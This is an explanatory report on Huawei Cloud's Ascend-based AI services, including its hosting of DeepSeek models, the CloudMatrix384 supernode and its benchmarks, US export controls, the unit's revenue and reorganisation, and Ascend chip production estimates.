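# Huawei Cloud: Ascend computing services and the hosting of DeepSeek models

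## Huawei Cloud, Ascend chips and export controls up to January 2025

Huawei Cloud is the cloud computing unit of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones. It rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. Its AI services run on Huawei's own Ascend chips, which do the work that Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) do in most of the world's data centres. In February 2025, Huawei Cloud and the Beijing start-up SiliconFlow began selling access to the language models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In autumn 2026, Huawei Cloud opened a service on a newer chip, the Ascend 950. US export controls keep the best foreign AI chips out of China, so Huawei Cloud's services are one measure of how far Chinese hardware can replace them.

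### Origins and size

Huawei Cloud dates its founding to 9 March 2017, when Eric Xu, then one of Huawei's rotating chief executives, announced a "Cloud BU" (business unit) at a partner conference. The first 20 services followed in June. Huawei had until then mostly built private clouds, which serve a single customer. The new unit would run a public cloud, which many customers share, a business Alibaba had been in since 2009. The unit planned to hire 2,000 people that year and named Amazon and Alibaba as its rivals, according to Reuters' *China’s Huawei Will Take on Amazon, Alibaba With New Cloud Services* (2017).

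Huawei then reorganised its cloud unit several times. It took the public cloud out of its corporate division in August 2017, combined it with private cloud, AI and computing at the end of 2019, and later made cloud and AI a main business group, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Makes Cloud & AI One of Its Main Business Groups*. Huawei broke up the group after 14 months, in April 2021, and moved the server and storage hardware to another department. An employee blamed the cloud's late start for its lag behind competitors, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei deactivates AI and cloud business group in restructuring* (2021).

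By 2024 Huawei Cloud was the second-largest cloud provider in China. Chinese customers spent $9.2 billion on cloud services in the first quarter of that year, according to Canalys figures reported in TechNode's *Alibaba leads cloud service market in China in Q1* (2024). Alibaba Cloud took 37% of that spending, Huawei Cloud 19% and Tencent Cloud 16%. For the third quarter, Canalys again gave Huawei Cloud 19%, with growth of 13%.

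Huawei Cloud's revenue from outside customers was 38.5 billion yuan (about $5.3 billion) in 2024, up from 35.5 billion the year before, according to Huawei's *Annual Report 2024*. That was less than a twentieth of the group's sales. Including sales to other parts of Huawei, the cloud business's revenue was 68.8 billion yuan. This total grew by 24.4%, according to Jiemian News, while outside revenue grew by about 8.5%. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from sales within the company, although Huawei also changed its internal charging rules that year, which makes the comparison less reliable. Jiemian News also reported that the Ascend AI cloud service grew sixfold, but its size is hard to judge without a starting figure.

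Huawei does not publish the cloud unit's profit or loss. Cao's South China Morning Post article, *Huawei revamps cloud computing unit to prioritise AI amid China-US tech war*, cited a report by the Chinese portal Sina that the unit lost money in 2024. TechNode relayed the same claim from unnamed sources. Neither article gave an amount.

### Three ways to get Ascend computing

A company can buy servers with Ascend chips and run them in its own building. Huawei counts those sales in its infrastructure business, which includes computing hardware, so they do not appear in the cloud revenue above.

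Customers can also rent Ascend chips in Huawei Cloud's data centres. At the end of 2024 Huawei Cloud had three AI computing centres in China, at Gui'an, Ulanqab and Wuhu. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper by staff of Huawei and SiliconFlow, describes ModelArts Lite, the product for these customers, as direct access to Ascend hardware. The customer gets a bare machine or a container (an isolated software environment) and has to install a model, optimise it and keep it running.

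The last way is to pay only for a model's output, which is called model as a service. Huawei Cloud's product for this is ModelArts Studio. Huawei Cloud loads a model onto its chips, the customer sends text and gets text back, and Huawei Cloud charges by the number of tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. The customer doesn't need to know which chip runs the model.

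Selling tokens has a considerable advantage for Ascend, whose software was its weakness, because Huawei Cloud deals with that software once for all customers. Customers who buy servers or rent chips have to deal with it themselves.

### The 910B, the 910C and CANN

Huawei calls its AI chips neural processing units, or NPUs. It released the first Ascend 910, for training AI models, in 2019. Its successor, the 910B, had reworked cores and more on-chip memory, and its raw performance was probably about a quarter higher, according to XPU.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void*. The 910C is essentially two 910Bs in one package, with two computing dies (single pieces of processed silicon) and twice the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Zuo and colleagues, who call the chip simply the Ascend 910, count eight memory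 stacks in the package. Each die has 24 cores for multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in a language model, and 48 for simpler element-by-element operations.

Joining two dies makes a chip more powerful without a better manufacturing process. The 910C, which is built this way, reached about 60% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design, according to a figure that XPU.pub traces to since-deleted DeepSeek reports. The ratio is consistent with the two chips' peak performance in the 16-bit number format common in AI. The H100 can also double its rate by switching to FP8, an 8-bit format that the 910C does not support.

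CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is the software layer between an AI program and the chip. It consists of a driver, a runtime that launches computations and manages memory, and libraries of operators, which are ready-made routines for tasks such as multiplying two matrices. Code written for CUDA will not run on CANN unmodified, because it calls Nvidia's libraries and its hand-tuned routines assume Nvidia's arrangement of cores and memory. How much has to change depends on how directly the code uses CUDA. Models written in PyTorch, the most common AI framework, use general operations, which a Huawei adapter passes to CANN. Routines written directly in CUDA for speed have to be rewritten, for instance in Huawei's own language, Ascend C, and fast serving systems for large models contain many such routines.

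Zuo and colleagues call porting existing work "almost friction-free", but users told the Financial Times that the 910 and its successors were unsatisfactory, mainly because of the software, according to XPU.pub. Huawei's own figures show that during 2024 it cut the average time to develop a typical operator from two person-months to one and a half person-weeks. The software problems are worst in training. Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, needs a narrower range of software, so XPU.pub sees Ascend as an alternative to Nvidia mainly for inference.

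### US export controls, 2019 to 2024

Huawei relies on its own chips largely because of export restrictions imposed by the US Department of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may ship goods under US export rules without a licence. The Bureau added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including its chip design company HiSilicon, with effect from 16 May 2019, citing an indictment of Huawei for violating US sanctions on Iran. The licence requirement covered every item subject to the export rules, and the Bureau would presume that applications should be denied, according to its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). Huawei lost ordinary access to American chips, design software and technology, apart from some dealings that a temporary licence allowed until August 2020.

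This left a gap, because HiSilicon could still design chips and have them made abroad. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made the original Ascend 910. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) closed that route by widening the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to goods made abroad if they are the product of certain US technology. According to EMSNow's *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule To Target Huawei*, foreign manufacturers now needed a licence to supply Huawei with certain items that Huawei had itself "produced or developed". Since every advanced chip factory used American tools or software, Huawei could no longer have its best designs made at TSMC.

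Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies until 17 August 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to those chips as well. The Bureau's rule, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), applied the control whenever a listed Huawei company was a party to the transaction, or whenever the item would go into something that such a company made, bought or ordered. The rule also added 38 affiliates to the list. Of these, 22 were Huawei Cloud companies, including Huawei Cloud Computing Technology and the Ulanqab company in China, and subsidiaries in Brazil, Germany, Singapore and South Africa. Huawei Cloud could now not lawfully equip its data centres with Nvidia's GPUs without US government approval.

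The next rules applied to China as a whole. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau imposed a licence requirement on AI chips above set levels of computing power and data-transfer speed between chips. This stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau replaced the link-speed test with limits based on computing power and computing power per unit of chip area, which also covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less computing power.

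Huawei had already lost access to Nvidia's best chips in 2020, so the 2022 limits on these chips affected its cloud only by preventing Alibaba and Tencent from continuing to offer them to customers. The 2022 rule did hurt Huawei by restricting sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China and American engineers' help to advanced Chinese factories. These restrictions affected SMIC, which Huawei had turned to for making its chips after losing TSMC.

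On 2 December 2024 the Bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made almost all of it, and the rule applied to the Korean companies' memory because it was made with American technology. As written, the August 2020 rule already covered memory for Huawei. The new rule covered any buyer in China, so another Chinese company could no longer lawfully import the memory and supply it to Huawei or any other Chinese designer of AI chips. Each 910C processor needs eight stacks of this memory and is of little use without them. From 2025 on, the main question about Huawei's cloud was how many chips the company could still make under these limits.

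### DeepSeek's models and how a cloud serves them

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, which has the same architecture, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 further to reason at length in writing before it answers. This improves its results on hard problems but makes each answer longer and therefore more expensive to produce.

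V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Both are mixtures of experts: most layers contain 256 "routed" experts, each a small network, and a router picks the eight that best suit each token. Another expert, which is shared, processes every token. According to Zuo and colleagues, only 37 billion parameters, between 5% and 6% of the total, are therefore used for any given token. An older design would use all of them. Using fewer parameters per token reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need eight different experts and all of them must be available. At one byte per parameter, each model takes up 671 gigabytes. Eight H800s, with 80 gigabytes each, have only 640 gigabytes in total, and processing users' requests takes memory beyond what the parameters need.

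Suppose a user sends a model a 4,000-token contract and gets back a 200-token summary. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the contract, many tokens at a time, and produces the first token of the summary. In the second stage, called decode, it generates the remaining 199 tokens one by one, because each depends on the contract and the summary so far. If the model reprocessed all of that text for every new token, it would process about 820,000 tokens in total. Instead, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in a KV cache, and processes about 4,200.

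Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, while decode does little per step but has to read parameters and cache from memory each time, so memory speed often limits how fast decode runs. This is one reason a ban on fast memory affects inference as much as training. DeepSeek reduced the load on memory with multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the KV cache by up to 93.3%. Zuo and colleagues report that DeepSeek also ran the two stages on separate groups of its own H800 GPUs, in units of 32 for prefill and 144 for decode.

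Huawei Cloud could host DeepSeek's models because DeepSeek published their weights, or parameters, for anyone to download. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, so they run only where it allows. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use without a fee, so any cloud with enough chips could host the model and sell its output. XPU.pub points out that Microsoft, like Huawei, did so.

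The model files do not include a fast serving system for every chip. DeepSeek had built its own system around Nvidia hardware and FP8. Anyone who wanted to serve the model efficiently on the 910C had to convert it to INT8, another 8-bit format, which the chip does support, and write new routines for exchanging tokens between experts on different chips.

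## February to September 2025: DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips

### The launch with SiliconFlow

On 1 February 2025, during the Lunar New Year holidays and twelve days after the release of R1, Huawei Cloud and SiliconFlow announced that customers could use V3 and R1 on Ascend hardware. SiliconFlow, a start-up founded in August 2023, runs other companies' models and sells access to them. It hosted DeepSeek's models on its own platform and set the prices, while Huawei Cloud supplied the computing power, according to Jiang's South China Morning Post article, *Huawei cloud unit powers DeepSeek models in China’s bid for AI autonomy*. V3 cost a discounted 1 yuan ($0.13) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, and R1 cost 4 yuan and 16 yuan respectively.

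SiliconFlow had run DeepSeek's V2 model on Nvidia's H100s but chose Ascend for V3 and R1 because of cost, according to the summary accompanying Caixin's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek’s Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025). Staying with Nvidia would have been expensive because V3 needs many GPUs and Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy H100s or H800s.

According to the same summary, SiliconFlow was serving V3 on Ascend as early as December 2024. Caixin labels the summary as AI-generated, and it may have confused the start of the service with DeepSeek's release of V3 that month. February is the better-supported date, because the two companies presented both models as a new joint service then. Eric Xu also said in his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) that Huawei's AI teams began working on inference for the DeepSeek boom in January.

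Neither company specified which chip the service used at launch. TechPowerUp's *Huawei Ascend 910B Accelerators Power Cloud Infrastructure for DeepSeek R1 Inference* names the 910B and credits the South China Morning Post, but Jiang's article there names no chip. Gizmochina says, without giving a source, that DeepSeek's inference in general uses the 910C. According to Xu, Huawei's teams worked until 30 April to make inference on both the 910B and the 910C keep up with customers' needs, so the service could have used either or both.

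Huawei Cloud said the models performed as well on its service as on "global premium" GPUs. Neither Jiang's report nor the account of the announcement in Pandaily's *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek* includes a benchmark or the name of a GPU. "Performance" could have meant speed, the quality of the answers or both. The claim was untestable until June, when Zuo and colleagues published measurements from a machine Huawei launched a month after the service began.

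Huawei Cloud soon had competitors. Tencent Cloud offered R1 on 2 February, and Alibaba Cloud and Baidu offered both models on 3 February, with Baidu giving free access for a limited time. Since anyone could download the weights, Huawei Cloud and SiliconFlow could compete only on price, speed and reliability, all of which depend on how efficiently the chips run the model.

### CloudMatrix384

An ordinary AI cluster has fast links within each server, typically about 256 gigabytes per second, and much slower ones between servers, at about 25, according to Zuo and colleagues. The slow links are a problem for a mixture of experts spread over many chips, because in almost every one of the model's 61 layers, each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its eight experts and the results have to be sent back.

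Huawei built CloudMatrix384 to avoid slow links between servers. It has 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 Kunpeng CPUs, Huawei's general-purpose processors, in 48 servers. A network called the Unified Bus connects all of them through switches. Bandwidth between chips in different servers is less than 3% lower than between chips in the same server, and the added delay is less than a microsecond. Software can therefore treat the 48 servers as one machine, which Huawei calls a supernode or SuperPod.

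The machine fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Copper cables do not reach that far at the necessary speed, so Huawei used optical ones. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that they use 6,912 transceivers. Huawei launched the hardware in March 2025 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, and CloudMatrix384 is the cloud service that Huawei Cloud built on it. By September, Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these machines for over 20 customers, according to Xu.

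Zuo and colleagues also describe CloudMatrix-Infer, the software that serves R1 on this machine. It runs prefill, decode and caching on separate pools of hardware, so an operator can enlarge one pool without enlarging the others. An operator might add prefill chips for a service that handles long documents, or decode chips for one that writes long answers.

A request first goes to a prefill group of 16 chips, with 32 dies in total. For each layer, every die holds eight of the 256 routed experts, a copy of the shared expert and a spare copy of a routed expert. After prefill, the group sends the KV cache to a decode group over a separate network.

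The decode group is ten times as large, with 160 chips and 320 dies, and each die holds one expert per layer. Of these dies, 256 hold the routed experts, 32 hold copies of the shared expert, and 32 hold spare copies of routed experts. Engineers call this 320-way expert parallelism. In each layer, a die reads a single set of parameters and applies it to all the tokens sent to it. A die with several experts would have to run them one after another while other dies waited.

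Spreading the experts over 256 dies requires a lot of communication. Sending tokens out to them took 152 microseconds and collecting the results took 149, compared with 194 and 360 microseconds for DeepSeek's software on Nvidia H800s. The Huawei machine was faster in these tests than Nvidia's hardware, which had to use the slower network between servers.

Caching uses the memory attached to the CPUs. When a user asks a second question about the same contract, the system can fetch the keys and values it already computed. In other serving systems, such as Nvidia's Dynamo, the request should go back to the server that holds them, even if that server is busy. On CloudMatrix384, any chip can read them at about the same speed, so the request can go to whichever chip is free. When the system could reuse the keys and values for 90% of the text, prefill throughput was 2.28 times its level without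 caching, and users waited 59% less for the first token.

To run R1 on the 910C, SiliconFlow converted the model from FP8 to INT8, which stores each value as a whole number multiplied by a scale. With a scale of 0.1, for example, 0.34 is stored as 3 and read back as 0.3. INT8 has only 256 whole numbers, so one extreme value in a group forces a larger scale for the whole group. If that scale is 1, the value 0.34 rounds to 0.

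To limit such losses, the conversion searches for the scales that change the layer's output least and applies transformations that spread extreme values more evenly. It keeps the most sensitive operations, such as routing tokens to experts, at higher precision. The conversion does not require retraining the model.

### The results against Nvidia's chips

Zuo and colleagues tested R1 on 256 of the machine's 384 chips, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode, mostly with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. They measured a prefill speed of 5,655 tokens per second per chip. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 6,688, is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load on all experts. In decode, each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second while each user received a token every 49.4 milliseconds, or about 20 a second.

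Decode throughput depends heavily on how long users will wait. A chip that serves 96 requests at once reads the parameters once per step for all of them. To give each user a token in under 15 milliseconds, the system had to cut the number of simultaneous requests to eight, and the chip's output fell to 538 tokens per second. Delivering answers about three times as fast therefore takes 3.6 times as many decode chips for the same total output.

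The table compares these results with figures for Nvidia's chips. SGLang is an open-source serving program. One teraflop (TFLOPS) is a trillion calculations per second, and the columns headed "per TFLOPS" divide each chip's speed by its theoretical peak.

| System | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Prefill per TFLOPS | Decode, tokens/s per chip | Decode per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384, tested | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
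| CloudMatrix384, perfect balance (projected) | 6,688 | 4.45 | – | – |
| SGLang on H100 | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| SGLang on H100, perfect balance (projected) | 7,417 | 3.75 | – | – |
| DeepSeek on H800, own service | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek on H800, profiling run | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

Per chip, the 910C was slower in both prefill and decode than SGLang on the H100 and DeepSeek's profiling run. It beat only the averages from DeepSeek's own service, which was handling real traffic. The 910C led in decode only when throughput was divided by peak computing power, which the figures imply is about 1,500 TFLOPS for the 910C and 1,980 for the Nvidia chips. In prefill, even after that division, it led only with the projected figure.

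The numbers also come from different teams that used different settings. In the decode tests with a known batch size, the Nvidia systems handled 128 requests at once, while Huawei's handled 96. Both the SGLang figure and Huawei's rely on multi-token prediction, in which the model guesses an extra token and checks it in the next step. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70% of the guesses would be correct.

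The evidence for Huawei is stronger on accuracy. Zuo and colleagues tested the INT8 version and DeepSeek's official service on the same 16 benchmarks in English, Chinese, mathematics and programming. The INT8 version scored lower on 11 and higher on five. Its largest shortfall was 0.73 points, on a test of short factual questions in Chinese, and its largest lead was 2.13 points, on a set of Chinese examination questions. Conversion to INT8 reduced accuracy very little on these tests.

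These results support the February claim if it meant the quality of the answers, but only a weaker version if it meant speed: that a 910C in a CloudMatrix384 comes fairly close to a 2022 Nvidia chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, a Huawei scientist said the company published the paper to build confidence in Chinese chips among Chinese developers. That aim may have influenced the choice of measure.

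Tokens per TFLOPS show how well software uses a chip, but not what the chip costs or how much electricity it needs. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 draws 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer GPUs, draws 145, according to Tom's Hardware. The Huawei machine has a higher peak, 300,000 TFLOPS against 180,000 in 16-bit formats, but needs about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. Patel and colleagues give similar figures of 4.1 times the power in total and 2.5 times per calculation.

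Patel and colleagues argue that the design's inefficient use of power matters little in China, where electricity is abundant and advanced chips are scarce. But the design also uses chips inefficiently, needing more than five times as many processors as Nvidia's rack to deliver less than twice the computing power.

Most Chinese customers could not buy Nvidia's GB200, so the H20, Nvidia's less powerful chip for China, was closer to their actual alternative. In September 2025, Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* claimed that CloudMatrix384 delivered three to four times the H20's inference performance per chip. The company was launching a service that sells tokens from CloudMatrix384 at the time.

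### Huawei Cloud's production system

The test with SiliconFlow used rented machines. For its own model service, Huawei Cloud uses xDeepServe, which also runs Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Huawei's xDeepServe team, 2025) describes how the system uses older chips too. Prefill runs on both the 910B and the 910C because it needs computing power more than fast links. Decode runs only on the 910C chips of CloudMatrix384.

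In its largest configuration, xDeepServe also splits the decode stage. Each layer of the model has an attention step, which relates the new token to the earlier text, and an expert step, which processes the token by itself. The work of attention grows with the length of the text, while the work of the experts depends only on the number of tokens. The team therefore ran the two steps on separate dies, assigning 288 of the machine's 768 dies to experts and 480 to attention. The attention dies form three groups of 160 that take turns, so while the experts process tokens from one group, the other two compute attention.

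This configuration handled 46,080 requests at once and reached 2,400 tokens per second per chip, at about 50 milliseconds per token. A simpler setup, with 288 dies that each did both kinds of work, reached the same speed per chip. In these tests, the split let one model instance fill a whole machine but did not increase the speed per chip.

The conditions were favourable. Every prompt and answer was about 2,000 tokens long, prefill took place beforehand or on other servers, and about 90% of the guesses in multi-token prediction were correct. With the 70% accuracy that Zuo and colleagues assumed, the simpler setup would have taken about 56 milliseconds per token, with a throughput of about 2,150.

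Real traffic is spread less evenly among the experts. In one layer of R1, the busiest expert received 30 times as many tokens as the average one, and all the other dies had to wait for it. xDeepServe counts the tokens sent to each expert, copies the busiest experts to spare places on other dies and divides the tokens among the copies. This made a pass through the model more than 40% faster in the team's test.

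A single failed chip can stop hundreds of others. At first the engineers restarted the whole cluster after a failure. Later versions of the system restart prefill and decode separately, or drop some of the spare experts and continue with fewer chips. After a brief network fault, the system repeats only the last step.

For live customers, Huawei Cloud aims to deliver the first token within two seconds and each later token within 35 milliseconds in most cases. The team reports one production workload that ran on 16 servers with 128 chips, half for prefill and half for decode. Prompts averaged 13,000 tokens and answers 2,100. The system met both targets, delivering the first token in 0.9 seconds and each later token in 34.8 milliseconds.

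The team does not report how many tokens each chip produced under this workload. The number was probably far lower than 2,400 per second, because the prompts were more than six times as long as in the peak test and the time limit was tighter. Both reduce the number of requests a chip can handle at once. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, tightening the limit from 50 milliseconds to 30 halved the output of a decode chip.

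### What a chip could earn

At published speeds and prices, a decode chip would generate roughly 112 yuan (about $15) an hour in revenue. It produces 1,943 tokens per second, or about 7 million an hour, and SiliconFlow charged 16 yuan per million tokens for R1's output in February.

This figure leaves out the chips that do prefill. Spread over all 256 chips in the test, revenue from output falls to 70 yuan per chip per hour. Customers also pay for input. At 4 yuan per million tokens, input processed at the measured prefill speed would add about 30 yuan, for a total of about 100 yuan per chip per hour.

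Even that estimate is close to the maximum, because it assumes that every chip is always busy. A provider needs enough chips for the busiest hours, and the spare ones earn nothing when few people use the service. Faster responses, discounts and free trials lower revenue further. The estimate also combines February's prices with speeds that Huawei and SiliconFlow published in June, after months of optimisation, so the service probably earned less per chip when it opened.

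Electricity takes only a small part of this revenue, despite the machine's high consumption. CloudMatrix384 draws 559 kilowatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the CPUs and the network. Even at one yuan per kilowatt-hour, an hour's electricity would cost about 1.5 yuan per chip before cooling. The service's profit therefore depended much more on the price of the chips and on how many hours a day customers used them.

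## From August 2025: the reorganisation of Huawei Cloud and the shortage of chips

### Restructuring, falsified results and a new chief executive

On 22 August 2025 Zhang Ping'an, then chief executive of Huawei Cloud, ordered a restructuring that merged or dissolved dozens of sub-departments. Huawei calls the new structure "3+2+1". The "3" stands for general computing, AI computing and storage, the "2" for databases and a platform for building AI applications, and the "1" for security. TechNode reported that the changes could affect thousands of employees, though one of Cao's sources said many might transfer to other jobs within Huawei. Huawei Cloud said it would put more resources into AI and computing. According to TechNode's sources, it also wanted to make a profit in 2025.

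Huawei Cloud was weaker in AI than in cloud services generally. In 2024 it had 10% of China's market for rented AI infrastructure, compared with Alibaba Cloud's 23%, according to data from the research firm IDC cited in Liang's *Huawei Cloud CEO demoted over data falsification scandal*.

The scandal in that title broke two months after the restructuring. On 18 October Huawei's internal disciplinary committee reportedly punished the unit's leaders for "data falsification and economic misconduct". It demoted Zhang by three levels, imposed the largest possible pay cut and issued a severe warning. It also demoted the chief technology officer, the head of marketing and sales and the head of partnerships by two levels each for poor oversight. Industry observers cited by Liang suspected that some divisions had exaggerated their results to keep up with Alibaba, often by reporting results before delivery.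 Liang's article does not give the amount falsified.

In November Huawei made Zhou Yuefeng, who had run its data storage products, chief executive of the cloud unit. Zhang became the unit's chairman, weeks after his demotion. The unit's research and development moved to Huawei's information and communications technology (ICT) organisation, which now oversees five cloud product lines, according to KrASIA's *Huawei Cloud reshuffles leadership* (2025). The ICT organisation also develops Huawei's network equipment and servers, so the engineers who build the cloud and those who build Ascend hardware came under the same management.

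### Revenue since 2025

Huawei Cloud's revenue from outside customers fell by 3.5% in 2025, to 32.2 billion yuan (about $4.6 billion), according to Huawei's annual report (*2025 年年度报告*). Revenue in the ICT infrastructure segment, which sells network equipment and servers, rose by 2.6% to 375 billion yuan.

The fall is relative to a 2024 figure of 33.3 billion yuan, although Huawei had originally published 38.5 billion. The group's total revenue for 2024 stayed at 862.1 billion yuan, so Huawei seems to have moved about 5 billion yuan from cloud to other segments rather than removing it from its accounts. Relative to the original figure, the fall would be more than 16%, most of it probably due to this change in accounting.

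Sales to other parts of Huawei brought the cloud segment's total to 72.1 billion yuan and now made up more than half of it. According to the annual report, cloud revenue grew in the Asia-Pacific region and the Americas, which suggests that outside revenue fell mainly in China, Huawei Cloud's largest market.

Pan and Chen, writing for Reuters, attributed the fall to fierce competition in China. TrendForce's *Huawei 2025 R&D Spending Reaches Record 192.3B Yuan, 22% of Revenue* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud revenue rose by 36% to 43.3 billion yuan in 2025. This must be a quarterly figure, because Alibaba's cloud business earned 118 billion yuan in the year to March 2025. Alibaba therefore earned more from cloud services in three months than Huawei did from outside customers in a year.

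Huawei published no segment figures for the first half of 2026, so it is unknown whether Huawei Cloud reached its profit goal. The company said only that all its businesses had grown, which would mean that cloud revenue was rising again. Group revenue rose by 9.6% to 467.8 billion yuan, but net profit fell by 36% to 23.8 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026). Research spending had grown by a quarter, and memory chips had become more expensive.

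### Selling chips or renting them out

Falling cloud revenue is weak evidence of lower demand for Ascend chips, because Huawei counts the servers it sells as ICT infrastructure and only the chips it rents out and the tokens it sells as cloud revenue. The cloud segment also includes databases, storage and ordinary computing, whose sales can fall while AI services grow.

The ICT segment's slow growth is also a poor measure of demand for Ascend, because the segment includes mobile and fixed networks, where telecom operators were spending cautiously. Huawei's chairman wrote in the annual report that the computing business "maintained rapid growth", but the report's segment table does not separate computing from networks, or Ascend from other processors.

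Selling a chip brings in the whole price at once, while renting it out spreads the revenue over years and leaves Huawei with the risk that the chip will stand idle. If the chip stays busy, Huawei Cloud can earn more from renting it over its lifetime than Huawei would from selling it. But when chips are scarce, selling machines to customers leaves fewer for Huawei's own cloud.

Huawei's leaders seem to prefer selling hardware. In the annual report, Sabrina Meng, then rotating chairwoman, called hardware Huawei's main way of making money. Guo Ping, chairman of the supervisory board, told newly hired graduates in 2026 that Huawei's goal in computing was "to become Nvidia", according to Zhou's *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (2026). Guo saw Huawei's advantage more in helping customers build and run their models than in its own models.

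This strategy requires Huawei to supply its cloud unit's competitors, which can then sell services on Huawei's chips. ByteDance and Alibaba were both planning to order the Ascend 950PR in early 2026, according to Reuters sources cited by TrendForce. Huawei Cloud is still useful to the chip business because it reaches customers who cannot buy a whole machine and gives Huawei's engineers experience running one. Huawei says more than 1,800 customers were using Huawei Cloud's AI computing services by the end of 2025.

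No public figure shows what share of Ascend chips Huawei Cloud runs. The number of supernodes Huawei has delivered does not indicate this share, because that number includes machines in customers' own data centres.

### The chip roadmap

Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) announced Huawei's plans for its next chips in September 2025, in the same speech where he described the work on DeepSeek's models. The table gives the chips' planned release dates and specifications.

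| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit (FP8) performance, TFLOPS | Memory, gigabytes | Memory speed, terabytes/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 | late 2027 | 2,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | 4,000 | 288 | 14.4 |

The two versions of the 950 have the same processor but different memory. The PR is for prefill and recommendation systems. The DT is for decode and training, so it has memory two and a half times as fast. Unlike the 910C, both support FP8, so developers no longer have to convert a model like R1 to INT8.

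The 950 is a step back in raw computing power. Its 8-bit peak is about a third below the 910C's 1,500 TFLOPS and half that of Nvidia's H100. Even the 970, due in late 2028, would fall short of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 rack, which reach about 5,000 TFLOPS each.

Xu's answer is to link more chips. In September 2026 he told journalists that Chinese manufacturing still limited Huawei's individual chips, but that the company had its own way of connecting them, according to the transcript in 华尔街见闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*. He said that Nvidia's 72-GPU rack has a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second inside the rack but only 0.2 between racks, while Huawei's Unified Bus carries up to 0.8 between racks.

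Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip company HiSilicon, gave a second reason, which is that Nvidia uses one protocol inside a rack and another between racks. He said switching between them takes a microsecond or more, while the equivalent step takes about 150 nanoseconds on Huawei's hardware, which uses a single protocol. Liao was comparing Huawei's hardware with a competitor's, but the basic advantage matches the measurements of CloudMatrix384 that Zuo and colleagues published in 2025.

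In September 2025 Huawei Cloud said it would enlarge its supernode, which links chips together, from 384 chips to 8,192. Better links do not increase the supply of chips, and customers who make up for weaker processors by using more of them add to the demand on Huawei's factories and suppliers.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Ascend production vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, citing people familiar with the plans. That implied about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum for all Ascend models.

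Other analysts started from the dies Huawei already had. Despite the US rules, TSMC had made large numbers of them for a company that appears to have been a front for Huawei. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials who put the number at more than two million. Patel and colleagues estimated 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs over 2024 and 2025. Kessler's figure may be so much lower because it was an estimate of manufacturing capacity, and chips assembled from stockpiled dies need no new die production.

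Huawei's deliveries provide a rough check on its chip output. The roughly 300 supernodes it had deployed by September 2025 contain about 115,000 910Cs. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that it had deployed more than 1,000 a year later. Those would contain at least 384,000 910Cs, so Huawei installed roughly 270,000 in supernodes in a year. Its total output was higher because it also sells chips in smaller servers, but these figures don't confirm that it reached 600,000 a year.

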